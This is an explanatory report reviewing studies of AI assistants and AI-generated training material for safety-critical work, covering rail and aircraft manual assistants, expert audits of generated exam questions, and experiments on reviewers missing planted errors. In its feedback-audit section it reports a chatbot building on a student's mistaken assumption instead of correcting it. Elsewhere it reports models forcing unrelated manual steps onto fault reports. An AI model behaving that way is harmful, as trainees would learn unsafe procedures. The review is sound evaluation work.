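The railway study comes closer to an estimate, because people who use the documents rated the answers. Russo and colleagues, at an Italian engineering company and the University of Bologna, built an assistant for three European train-control specifications, one of them 701 pages long. Confidentiality agreements ruled out online services, so the team used small models that could run on the company's own machine. The first two versions used Zephyr-7B, further trained on question-and-answer pairs, many written by the company's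 engineers. The third used Google's gemma-3-4b-it.

Five employees with no experience of generative AI rated the answers from 1 to 4 in three rounds. The first round had 108 questions.

| Version | Rated 1 (worst) | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 (best) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 44% | 13% | 20% | 23% | 2.2 |
| Second | 30% | 11% | 20% | 39% | 2.7 |
| Third | 15% | 10% | 13% | 62% | 3.2 |

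The averages here are calculated from the paper's percentages. The paper gives the first average as 1.25, which doesn't match those percentages and makes the first round of changes look almost three times as effective as it was. The improvement is still large. Between versions, the developers changed the search, the instructions, the handling of tables and finally the model, so it's unclear from the ratings which change helped most.

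Even after this work, about one answer in seven got the lowest rating. The testers reported that the assistant had trouble with very long tables and with questions whose answers were scattered through a specification. It could not use diagrams at all. The true error rate may be higher than the ratings suggest, because the testers were told to consult the specification when in doubt, and a convincing wrong answer would not have made them doubt it. For 68 of the first 108 questions, they could compare the response with one a colleague had written in advance, but the developers had already used those questions to choose and evaluate the model.

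The assistant's automatic guardrail blocks any response whose average similarity to the retrieved chunks is below 0.5. This should stop off-topic responses, but it is poor at catching wrong numbers, because changing one digit in a sentence copied from the specification hardly changes its similarity to the original.

Ha and colleagues scored their Cessna assistant in a similar way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 400 questions with reference answers from the manual, and two maintenance researchers and two certified technicians reviewed them. Each question came from known pages, so the total number of relevant pages was known, which avoids the doubt over the DOT study. The first page retrieved was the right one about 69% of the time, and the top five included the right page about 93% of the time. For questions about cautions and safety notes, the top five included it 94.5% of the time, so roughly one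 such question in 18 reached GPT-4.1 without the page that answered it. Retrieval may be less accurate for real technicians' questions, since questions written from a page tend to share its vocabulary.

To evaluate the answers, the researchers measured how close in meaning each response was to the reference answer for 100 of the questions. The average similarity was 87.2%, but that isn't the percentage of answers that were correct. In one of their examples, GPT-4.1 gave the right torque range for a tube fitting, 450 to 500 inch-pounds, and scored 86.6%, slightly below average. The same sentence with a range of 45 to 50 would probably have scored about as well. No technician judged whether the generated answers were safe to follow.

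Ha and Islam checked their results item by item, but on only eight questions. Their assistant returned the correct set of tools for six questions, including two that needed none, and left tools out for the remaining two.

None of these tests involved trainees. *Takeaways from Applying LLM Capabilities to Multiple Conversational Avatars* (Maslych, Ghasemaghaei and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant for them. The user inspects a hydraulic press in virtual reality and asks questions, which a small model answers from the manual. Because safety training calls for precise responses, the developers set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choice is, to zero. This makes right and wrong answers alike more repeatable. The developers showed the system at informal demonstrations and report no test of its accuracy.

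### Questions the procedure doesn't cover

Trainees will also ask about things the manual doesn't cover. DiagFlowBench tests how assistants handle such questions, using 50 troubleshooting flowcharts from a consumer manufacturer that cover faults such as a conveyor belt drifting off track. Gil de Avalle and colleagues used the flowcharts to generate 1,676 conversations between an operator and an assistant. In half of them, the operator at some point reports a symptom or fault that has no branch in the flowchart, or asks about something unrelated. The assistant should then recognize that the procedure doesn't apply and either ask for clarification or refer the operator to someone else.

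The ten models invented a step, which the researchers call fabrication, in only 2.2% to 8.6% of responses to these off-procedure remarks. Far more often, the models named a real step from the flowchart that the operator's remark gave no reason to take. The researchers call this forced mapping, and its rate ranged from 15.7% for Llama 3.3 70B to 67.4% for Qwen3 30B. GPT-OSS 120B had the lowest fabrication rate, so a test that measured only fabrication would have ranked it first, even though it forced a mapping 43.1% of the time.

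This kind of error can survive a hasty check against the source because the manual contains the step word for word. The reviewer has to know what the trainee asked and whether the step fits that situation, which is the third step of the claim-by-claim check. A link to the source may even make the advice more persuasive. The models did best with questions unrelated to the task and worst with symptoms that resembled the flowchart's text. A new worker is also least likely to notice the mismatch when the symptoms resemble the text.

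One mistake also tended to lead to another. After a model fabricated a step or forced a mapping, it named the correct next step only 1% to 9% of the time on the following turn, even though the operator was back on the procedure. An instructor who samples single answers from a log could easily treat the second mistake as isolated and miss its cause in the previous answer.

The standard prompt already included an instruction not to suggest a step when nothing matched. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to make that decision the main task, forced mapping fell to between 9.0% and 11.6% in the three models that had been best at declining. The researchers doubt that such a prompt would be practical in daily use, where an assistant has other instructions to follow.

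Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged all these responses. Two doctoral students labeled a sample of 100, and the model's labels matched their settled labels almost as well as the students' own labels had matched each other. Most disagreements were over whether a vague response counted as naming a step. In the worst case, these disagreements could shift the forced-mapping rate by 8.7 percentage points for one model and by less than four for eight of the ten, which wouldn't change the ranking. The exact rates may not carry over to a current assistant in a maintenance depot, because the conversations are synthetic and come from one company's procedures, and none of the ten models is among the strongest now available. An agency can run the same kind of test cheaply by asking its assistant about faults it knows the manual omits.

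### Letting instructors test and correct answers

Lian's system, MARK, lets instructors do this testing. It is a RAG assistant for university courses and customer support. Before release, instructors question the assistant in a testing panel that looks like the students' screen and compare its responses with the ones they expect. After release, a monitoring panel lists the responses from any period they select, with a box beside them for a corrected version. When the instructor clicks "Save", the correction goes straight into the document collection, and the assistant can retrieve it for later questions. Students can also rate responses.

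This arrangement is practical, and it keeps the record an agency would need to find and correct a wrong live answer. But it has weaknesses for safety-critical work. A saved correction immediately becomes a source without a second person's approval, so an instructor's mistake can reach every later student who asks about the point. The passage that led to the wrong answer may also still be in the collection, and a differently worded question may retrieve that passage instead of the correction.

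Another setting controls how far the language model may go beyond the documents, from 0 for retrieved text only to 100 for unrestricted use of outside knowledge. The low end is clearly better for safety-critical training. Lian mentions language models explaining a wing's lift with the misconception that the air above and below must reach the trailing edge at the same time, which professors had already corrected in class. In civil aviation maintenance, Zhang and colleagues found that models answered only 60% to 70% of multiple-choice questions correctly. But how well the setting works depends on the model's instructions. Lian writes that MARK's prompt tells the model to rely strictly on the retrieved content, but the printed prompt only tells it to be a patient teaching assistant, refer to the earlier conversation, decline questions outside its knowledge and be concise.

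Lian tried MARK in a fluid mechanics course in the fall of 2023. Few students used it, and many of their questions were about exam dates and deadlines. When they asked how to solve a homework problem, MARK gave the complete solution. The panels' design is worth copying in part, but Lian does not report how many answers were wrong or how many the instructors corrected, so there is no evidence yet that instructors who have the panels catch more errors.

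### Quoting the manual or explaining it

Another way to reduce errors in live answers is to quote the source text instead of having the model write the answer. *SEBRAG* (2025) describes a system for aircraft maintenance in which the language model uses a tool to extract a passage from the retrieved text and returns it as the answer. *A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search* (2025) uses the assistant to find the right task in a certified manual, whose text must stay unaltered and traceable to its revision. Ten licensed technicians tried that system with questions in English and Korean, although the manuals were only in English. Across this trial and a set of synthetic questions, the system found the right task more than 90% of the time and cut lookup time by over 95%, from minutes to seconds.

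A model that only quotes the manual can't alter a number or invent a step. Review is also quicker, because the reviewer doesn't have to trace each claim and can concentrate on whether the passage is the right one, current, applicable and complete. A quoted passage can still fail any of these checks. Quoting the wrong page does as much harm as paraphrasing it, and quotation doesn't prevent forced mapping, where the steps are already genuine.

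The case for explanation is strongest with beginners. Studies that Ha and colleagues cite describe maintenance manuals as hard to read and badly organized. The Cessna manual also doesn't list the ordinary hand tools for a task, because its writers expect technicians to know them. Trainees don't know them yet, and may need to hear why a step matters before they remember to do it. Some answers can't be quoted from a single passage, as the railway engineers found when their questions drew on paragraphs that were far apart.

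An agency could quote the manual for whatever a trainee will act on, such as steps, limits and warnings, and keep the explanation visibly separate. Explanations of common tasks can be prepared in advance, so that the live assistant mostly has to find material. This division is based on how the errors arise, but none of these studies tested it with trainees. The quotation would also have to cover the whole task. An extract from the antenna procedure that begins with the four screws would be accurate word for word but would leave out the master switch.

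## What experts find when they audit AI-written teaching material

An agency that prepares its quizzes and explanations in advance can have experts judge every item before a trainee sees it. Medical schools have published detailed results of such reviews. *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated multiple-choice questions in clinical pathology* (Ould Ismail, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how teachers at a US medical center sorted 260 questions into those to keep, edit or discard. In *GenAI and Faculty Collaboration...* (McLin, Croniger and Wilson-Delfosse, 2025), three experts reviewed 100 anatomy questions. A smaller audit, *Artificial intelligence-assisted feedback in pharmacology education* (Stephenson, Morrigan and colleagues, 2026), covers 20 files of feedback on students' written answers.

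| Material | Model | Date | Kept as written | Edited | Rejected or left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260 pathology questions | GPT-4 | 2024–25 | 108 (41.5%) | 86 (33.1%) | 66 (25.4%) |
| 100 anatomy questions | GPT-4o | Published July 2025 | 33 | 18 | 49 |
| 20 pharmacology feedback files | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | March–October 2025 | 12 (60%) | 8 (40%) | 0 |

These models are much less capable than the best ones available in late 2026, and the other audits that name their models used ones from 2025 or earlier. Newer models probably make fewer factual errors, so the results are better evidence of the kinds of problems that occur than of how common they are today.

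### Rejected questions and false questions

The pathology teachers discarded 66 of the 260 questions (25.4%), but only 14 (5.4%) for technical inaccuracy. Seven of those 14 had no correct option. Of the other discarded questions, 28 were too easy or too hard, 19 had the wrong focus for the course, and two repeated other questions. The teachers gave no reason for discarding the remaining three.

The true error rate is higher than 5.4%, because the teachers also corrected factual errors in some questions. One teacher commented that an answer was "totally incorrect as initially written", and another disagreed with the marked answer and rewrote the question so that a different option was best. The paper doesn't break down the 86 edits by cause, so the rate could range from about 5%, if none of them corrected a factual error, to nearly 40%, if all of them did. Even at 5%, a set of 1,000 questions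 would contain 50 errors before review, compared with 20 at the 2% assumed in the calculation of escaped errors.

An audit also counts only the errors its reviewers notice, and experiments with planted errors show that reviewers miss some. If the pathology teachers noticed two thirds of the inaccurate questions, the recorded 5.4% would mean a true rate of 8.1%. Most questions had a single reviewer, typically the teacher who would use them in class that week.

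In the anatomy audit, the experts called 17 questions unusable, mainly because of factual errors. Some gave away the answer or were too ambiguous to answer. McLin and colleagues describe the other 83 as "potentially usable", but the experts left out 32 of them, 13 because they disliked the structure and 19 because they thought the question didn't fit the curriculum.

The experts rejected those 19 questions even though they followed the school's published learning objectives and study guide, which the developers had given the chatbot. One expert recalled colleagues saying "no, I don't teach it". What the teachers taught no longer matched what the school had written down. The same thing could easily happen in a maintenance depot, where an instructor might reject a generated lesson for following the written procedure when crews do the job another way. Rather than just deleting the lesson, somebody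 then has to find out whether the procedure is out of date or the crews have a bad habit.

Results also varied by topic. Teachers kept 60% of the molecular pathology questions unchanged but discarded 42% of the clinical microbiology questions. In anatomy, the experts found all 20 questions on the male genitourinary system potentially usable, but 13 of the 20 on the female system. Ould Ismail and colleagues suggest that molecular pathology is easier for a model because it relies on codified rules, whereas microbiology depends on laboratory workflows, regional patterns of disease and changing drug resistance. If so, a model should do better with a published taper formula than with one depot's routine for isolating a machine. But different people reviewed each subspecialty, and some may have been stricter. Whatever the cause, an average across topics would be a poor guide to any single topic.

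Clarity seemed to influence the teachers' decisions more than accuracy did. They scored each question from 1 to 5 on both. An extra point for clarity raised the odds of a better outcome by 68%, while an extra point for accuracy raised them by 31%, a result that could be due to chance. The discarded questions averaged 4.2 out of 5 for accuracy. Giving more weight to clarity makes sense for a weekly class in which a teacher talks through every answer, but it would be worrying in safety training, because language models' writing is clear whether or not it is accurate.

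### What goes wrong in a test question

*Not Ready for Prime Time* (Lipow and Rowe, 2025), a study from the US Naval Postgraduate School, examines AI-generated test questions for an online course that introduces veterans to artificial intelligence. The questions came from four openly available models (Cogito, Gemma, Granite and Dolphin), all small enough to run on a single graphics card. About 8% of the multiple-choice questions and 24% of the true/false questions were unusable. The study found no unusable questions among those that asked students to fill in a blank or write a sentence, but many of these were vague or tested only memorized definitions.

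The most common fault in multiple-choice questions was more than one defensible answer, even though the instructions asked for exactly one. Some questions were out of date, including one that treated creating art as an uncommon use of AI. The models also made errors on questions containing "not", sometimes marking the wrong option as correct. If a roadwork quiz asking which device a crew does *not* need had this error, a trainee who answered correctly would be marked wrong and could learn a dangerous rule.

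Other faults let students pass without knowing the material. "True" was the correct answer to 78% of the true/false questions. In multiple-choice questions, the correct option was on average 45% longer than the wrong ones, or 20% longer when the models worked from course documents. Asking the models for shorter correct options helped only a little. When the researchers explained that a student could pass by always choosing the longest option, the models cut the difference to less than 5%. Every statement in such a quiz can be true, so a reviewer who checks only the facts will approve it, even though trainees can pass it after learning a wrong figure or nothing at all.

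Lipow and Rowe also had the models grade completed tests in which the simulated student had chosen the answer marked correct for every question. In about 70% of the multiple-choice tests, the grading model misread which option the student had picked. An agency has no reason to use a language model for this job, since ordinary software can compare a letter with an answer key.

The researchers concluded that generated tests were too unreliable to use without human correction. They admit that this may be partly due to the use of small models. They also don't report using independent raters, so the 8% and 24% depend on their own judgment of what is usable. The types of fault are more informative than the percentages, and the pathology teachers complained of several of the same faults.

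### Feedback with warnings missing

The pharmacology audit more closely resembles live answering, because the model had to respond to what each student had written. Twenty students training in the UK as physician associates, who work under a doctor's supervision, each answered four short questions about how drugs work, how they interact, their side effects, and how to explain the drugs to patients. A custom chatbot wrote feedback using a marking scheme and official product information for 100 common drugs. An experienced pharmacology teacher reviewed each feedback file before the student received it.

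The teacher amended eight files, four of them for major faults. Typically, the feedback left out a critical adverse reaction or a contraindication (a condition in which a patient should not take the drug), even though the chatbot had official information to work from. One file gave the wrong ingredients for a combination inhaler.

Stephenson and colleagues also describe a fault that a fact-checker could easily miss. When a student's answer rested on a mistaken assumption, the chatbot sometimes based its feedback on that assumption instead of correcting it. The equivalent in roadwork would be feedback that corrects the cone spacing in a trainee's 330-foot merging taper but doesn't mention that 330 feet is the wrong length. To catch this, a reviewer has to read the trainee's answer as well as the feedback.

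Four major faults in 20 files is a rate of 20%, but with so few files, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. Each file covered four answers, so if each faulty file contained one major fault, the rate per answer was 5%. The same teacher reviewed the files and decided which faults were major.

The study is unusually useful for planning because it timed the review. Reviewing and correcting all 20 files took 56 minutes, or 2 minutes 48 seconds per file. Marking by hand took an average of 8 minutes 28 seconds per file, which would come to about 2.8 hours for the class, so the teacher's time fell by about two thirds. The 15-fold reduction in the paper's abstract compares only the 34 seconds the chatbot took to write a file with the time a teacher took to mark one. Including review, the whole process took 67 minutes, about 2.5 times faster than marking by hand.

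A single marker reviewed the AI's feedback in an average of 42 seconds per answer, including corrections, but the timing doesn't show whether that was long enough. A colleague from outside the pharmacology course later rated five of the AI's feedback files alongside human ones, but the study does not report how many errors the first reviewer had missed. Students gave the corrected feedback a median of 4 out of 5 for usefulness. They never saw the uncorrected version, so their rating is little evidence of its quality.

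### Why test statistics cannot show that a question is true

Examiners usually judge a question by how people answer it, and generated questions can do well by that standard. *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions...* (Linde, Fichter and colleagues, 2026) describes a June 2025 study in which 82 medical students and 46 physicians in Cologne took a 48-question practice exam on medical imaging and radiotherapy. Specialists had written half the questions, and an April 2025 version of GPT-4o had written the other half on the same topics. The examinees did not know which questions were which.

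The researchers compared the difficulty and discrimination of human-written and AI-generated questions. Difficulty is the proportion of examinees who choose the answer marked correct, so a higher figure means an easier question. Discrimination is the correlation between choosing that answer and doing well on the exam overall. Average difficulty was 0.65 for the human-written questions and 0.67 for the generated ones, and average discrimination was 0.27 and 0.29, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. When examinees guessed whether a human or an AI had written a question, they were right 49% of the time.

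Both statistics rely on the answer key being correct. Suppose a quiz asks for the shortest merging taper that closes a 12-foot lane at 55 mph, and the key gives 330 feet instead of the correct 660. The examiner gives the quiz to 100 trainees and divides them into a stronger and a weaker half by total score. The invented results below use a simple measure of discrimination, the share of the stronger half who chose the key's answer minus the share of the weaker half who did.

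| Where the trainees learned the rule | Stronger half choosing 330 | Weaker half choosing 330 | Difficulty | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lesson with the same mistake | 40 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 0.67 | +0.26 |
| The manual | 5 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 0.25 | −0.30 |

In the first row, the question looks sound because the most diligent trainees have learned the wrong figure best. In the second, the negative discrimination is a clear sign of a problem, since the stronger trainees are losing a mark for knowing the right figure. Statistics can therefore expose a wrong answer key only if enough trainees learned the right answer elsewhere. They are least likely to help when the same model wrote both the lesson and the quiz, and they can't detect a missing warning that no question covers.

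The imaging result also depends on human screening. GPT-4o wrote two candidate questions for each topic, and a team of five looked for factual errors, ambiguity and unsuitable difficulty before choosing one. For two of the 24 topics, both candidates failed and the team had to prompt the model again. The study therefore compared generated questions that had passed review with human-written questions that a second specialist had checked. With only 24 questions on each side, it could easily have missed a real difference of 10 percentage points in difficulty.

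A larger field study, *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams*, gives similar results across 91 college classes with nearly 1,700 students. A language model repeatedly criticized and revised its own questions, which then performed about as well as expert-written questions for standardized exams. The researchers used item response theory, which estimates question difficulty and student ability together from the pattern of answers. More students make these estimates more precise, but the method still relies on the answer key.

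Pilot statistics are worth collecting. AIR (2025), a US research organization, told its model about the intended test-takers and good question-writing practice, but some generated questions still raised statistical flags in a pilot with a sample of about 700. A flag gives a reviewer good reason to reread the question against the source, though it doesn't prove that the question is wrong.

### Military courseware

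Armed forces train large numbers of people from technical manuals, so their experience should carry over to infrastructure work better than that of medical schools, but papers on military training report more about speed than about errors. *Next-Gen Instructional Design* (Benedict and Zais, 2025) describes a US Navy program that includes aviation training and employs more than 140 course designers. Benedict and Zais describe the drafts produced by their company's tools, which combine RAG with language models, as 80–90% complete. Average development time fell from 24 hours to 8 for a trainee guide and from 16 hours to 4 for a lesson plan. The paper does not name the models.

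Subject experts review each draft after a course designer finishes it. Some complained that the AI-generated content was occasionally incomplete, incorrect or badly structured, which they regarded as a minor loss of quality. The paper doesn't count the errors or give examples. Its evidence that quality held up comes from informal surveys of the designers' team leaders.

The estimated savings also look too high. The paper's formula counts 16 hours saved for each guide and 12 for each lesson plan, then subtracts only the cost of running the models. Benedict and Zais acknowledge that the experts may have to review more carefully, but the formula doesn't subtract that review time. In an agency short of experienced staff, those hours are the hardest to spare. The paper also treats users' distrust after poor results as resistance to be overcome. Some of it may be, but a designer who has seen the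 tool make mistakes has good reason to check its next draft more carefully.

Koenig, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Combat Casualty Care Training*, tested how well several OpenAI models wrote multiple-choice questions for military and civilian responders. They rated 86.6% of GPT-4o's question sets as high quality, using the question-writing guidance of the National Board of Medical Examiners, a US organization that develops medical exams. Human and AI raters agreed closely. Creating the questions with AI was about 31 times as fast as having an expert write them. But a well-constructed question can still have a wrong answer. An instructor would also need to know what was wrong with the other 13.4%, and whether any of those faults could lead a responder to harm a casualty.

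*Policy Considerations for Mitigating Risks Associated with Developing Training Using Generative AI* (Norman and Lacy, 2025) recommends a fixed order of review. A course designer first checks the teaching sequence and format, then a subject expert checks technical and operational accuracy and signs off. Safety-critical content may need a second expert or a reviewer from another specialty. The organization logs each prompt and output with the date and model version, and tracks how often experts reject generated material, a figure missing from the Navy paper. Norman and Lacy work for a company that makes a courseware generator, and they report no results from using this procedure.

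A reviewed lesson can also become wrong when the manual behind it changes. By some estimates, the US Army has a backlog of several hundred person-years of updates to its training material. Nye, Ambite and colleagues (2025), in *Training Developer Feedback on AI for Revision of Content (ARC)*, built a tool that compares lessons with old and new editions of Army publications and flags passages that may need revision. Training developers at four Army centers rated it an average of 5.5 out of 6 for whether it would increase productivity. This rating measures expected usefulness, not how many outdated passages the tool finds. The developers' needs differed, and some wanted detailed auditing of safety-critical instructions from technical manuals.

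Argonne National Laboratory's *LLM Generation of Online Courses from a Curated Set of Documents*, dated September 2025, covers courses on nuclear safeguards, the inspections and accounting meant to keep nuclear material in peaceful use. The laboratory gave a language model documents chosen by experts and found terminology errors and gaps in coverage in the output. It recommends that experts validate the material. As with omitted steps, reviewers need to start from what the course should cover to find the gaps, and Argonne's team had experts add to the generated learning objectives. Safeguards work is very different from repairing a reactor pump, but the project was prompted by the retirement of senior specialists, which also worries highway agencies.

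*Transforming Technical Documentation into On-Demand Adaptive Training Content* (Cross, Guallar-Blasco and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that is closer to maintenance but still at a preliminary stage. It is meant to turn technical manuals into full guides for novices, short refreshers for experienced staff, and prompts during the job. The refreshers complicate review because they are supposed to leave things out, so a reviewer has to decide whether each omission is safe for the person who will read it.

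The item-by-item counts all come from medicine, social work or a course on AI. None comes from rail, power, aviation or construction training, so an agency in those fields can use the list of faults but not the rates. Its rate could be lower where the work follows published formulas and higher where it depends on site procedures the model was never given.

### How far reviewers agree

An audit's result also depends on who does it. Linde and colleagues asked four experts to rate 24 exam questions for suitability and teaching quality, and measured their agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between questions. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. The experts' ratings scored 0.18 for suitability and 0.07 for teaching quality. Agreement may have been low partly because the questions had already passed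 screening and differed little in quality. Experts should agree more often on whether a taper is 330 or 660 feet long, but many decisions to keep or discard a question are more like the judgments on which these four disagreed.

Nursing teachers had similar trouble. In *The NEIA Tool*, Simms tested a 14-category scoring guide for questions in the style of the US nursing license exam. Individual teachers had an intraclass correlation of 0.32 and matched the experts' judgment 47% of the time. AI models using the same guide reached 0.71 and 70%. These results make an AI reviewer a reasonable candidate for a first reading, but a reviewer can be consistent and still miss the same omission every time.

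A larger panel may also find more to change, since each added reviewer is another chance for someone to object. *Expanding the Team* describes a 12-question test for social work interns, drafted with ChatGPT and reviewed by five experts. They found most of the questions relevant, but nine of the 12 needed modification. The pathology reviewers, who mostly worked alone, edited only a third of their questions. The two tests differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison.

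None of this shows that people write better questions. *AI-generated multiple-choice questions in health science education* (Reid, French and colleagues, 2025) reports that experienced teachers often write flawed ones too. It cites one report of significant flaws in up to 85% of teachers' multiple-choice questions, and a 2016 study that found flaws in 70% of the questions in Spain's exam for medical residents. Those flaws include clues that reveal the answer and wrong options that nobody would choose, as well as factual errors, so the percentages can't be compared with the 5.4% of pathology questions discarded as inaccurate.

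The pathology and anatomy audits had no human-written questions for comparison, so they can't show whether the reviewers would have judged a colleague's work less harshly. The pathology teachers had also volunteered to use generated questions, which may have made them more forgiving than their colleagues. An agency with an old question bank could run a fairer test by mixing those questions with generated ones, hiding which are which, and having instructors check them all against the current manual. Some of the old questions will probably be wrong too.

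## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors, and what helps them

The simplest way to measure how many errors reviewers miss is to plant errors in the material they review. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians each checked 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, edited them as they saw fit and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of these, and only one physician dealt with all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The detection rate was therefore about one third, the value assumed earlier in calculating escaped errors.

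Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft had a typo in a drug name, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. A physician could catch the first two errors by looking them up, but had to compare the draft with the patient's message and notice what was missing to catch the others. Yet for each of the four drafts, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to fix the error, according to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025).

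Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent any given faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed the error, so at least four must have edited the draft but left the error in place. An agency therefore can't treat a reviewer's edits as proof that the reviewer checked the facts.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many correct drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because every physician saw the same mix of drafts. No physicians wrote replies from scratch, so the experiment also can't rule out that some would have overlooked the same symptoms without AI.

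### Reviewers with the requirements in front of them

Unlike physicians answering messages, who rely heavily on memory, an instructor can open the manual. A programming experiment from October 2026 is a closer match in this respect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six small Python tasks. In each, an AI agent wrote a function to a written list of requirements, which participants could reopen whenever they liked. Two of the six functions had a silent defect, meaning that the code broke a requirement but still passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned participants that those checks covered only basic functionality.

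The participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's assurance that a lesson is correct may therefore be weak evidence that it is. Asking how thoroughly the reviewer checked might be more useful. Participants rated their thoroughness at an average of 4.1 out of 5 on the defects they caught and 3.5 on those they missed, and the difference was larger among people who had caught one defect and missed the other.

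Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes went into repairing the code, so the difference isn't all time spent finding the defect. But participants also spent 62% of their time not typing when they caught the defect, compared with 43% when they missed it, which fits with more reading and thinking.

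Many participants who missed a defect had checked something. Dissanayake and colleagues describe some who ran generic tests that could not expose the fault, and others who produced evidence of the fault but misread it. A reviewer of the lesson with the 330-foot merging taper would make a similar mistake by recalculating half of 12 × 55, getting 330, and approving the lesson. The arithmetic is right, but the reviewer would not have checked whether the half-length rule applies.

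Skill in the subject helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The task mattered more than skill, since participants fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another. An agency that measures how often its reviewers catch one kind of error should therefore expect a different rate for other kinds.

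*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites a worse result from an experiment at a major machine learning conference, where one of 79 human peer reviews identified an inserted flaw. But peer reviewers mainly judge whether a paper deserves publication, and few check every line, as a reviewer of safety training should.

### Wrong advice, from a machine or from anyone

Training people to be critical of AI seems an obvious remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in mid-2025. The 44 participating physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional references and advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians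 had access to the original advice. For the other half, the researchers had put serious errors into the advice on three cases.

NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group consulted the advice. Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The advice contained errors in only half the cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the errors lowered scores on the affected cases by an average of about 28 points.

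In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) points out that every participant in the trial had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The loss might have been larger without the course, so the trial doesn't show that the course was useless.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise the more basic objection that the trial shows how wrong information affects a diagnosis, which isn't the same as automation bias. A physician misled by a bad textbook would also score lower, with no automation involved. To separate the two effects, a trial needs a group that gets the same wrong advice on the same cases but believes it comes from a human expert. Automation bias in the strict sense is the extra harm the advice does when people think a machine wrote it. A group with no advice would also help, because sound advice may have raised the control group's scores above their unaided level.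 If so, part of the 14-point difference would reflect help that the other group didn't get.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels, which supports the objection, at least for that task. Wrong advice can still be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy below the unaided baseline.

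A missed error reaches the trainee whether reviewers defer to machines in particular or to any confident text, but the cause matters when an agency chooses a remedy. If reviewers defer to any confident text, warning them about AI will achieve little, and lessons written by a respected colleague need the same check against the manual. If the problem is specific to machines, telling reviewers how often the machine is wrong should help.

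### How far experience protects a reviewer

The best-known evidence on experience comes from an older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with category suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists' accuracy fell steeply when they saw a wrong suggestion:

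| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well except when the system made errors. A supervisor who judged reviewers by how they handled correct material would have had no reason to prefer the experienced ones.

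*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, October 2026) is more encouraging about expertise. The researchers gave 20 radiology residents in Türkiye 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. When the estimate was wrong, residents in their first three years chose the right next step 45.3% of the time, down from 77.3% when it was right. Residents in their last two years, who had all completed a breast imaging rotation, did about equally well in both situations (90.7% and 89.3%). Their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for the junior residents.

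The difference may be due to format, since Dusunceli Atman and colleagues described the findings in words, while Dratsch's readers had to interpret images. A senior resident who reads a textbook description of a tumor next to an estimate of low risk can easily see that the two conflict. If this explanation is right, experienced reviewers should do best when the evidence is presented next to the claim. But the two studies differ in other ways, and ten senior residents from one study are too few to confirm it. In that study, ChatGPT-4 Turbo also generated the cases, and two radiologists decided which answers were correct.

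Both studies suggest that a junior instructor is a poor choice as the only reviewer. The experience that helped was experience doing the work itself, as in the programming experiment.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Errors were common in all these experiments, affecting four of Biro's 18 drafts, 12 of Dratsch's 40 test mammograms and half of Qazi's cases. A reviewer of training content might find an error in only one of every 20 or 50 items, and research on visual search suggests that reviewers are more likely to miss errors when they are rare.

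When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them and raise fewer false alarms. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this effect has appeared in radiology and airport baggage inspection. Training doesn't remove it. A 2013 paper by Wolfe and colleagues on newly trained airport screeners, cited in *Too Much of the Same* (2026), states in its subtitle that trained observers miss rare targets too.

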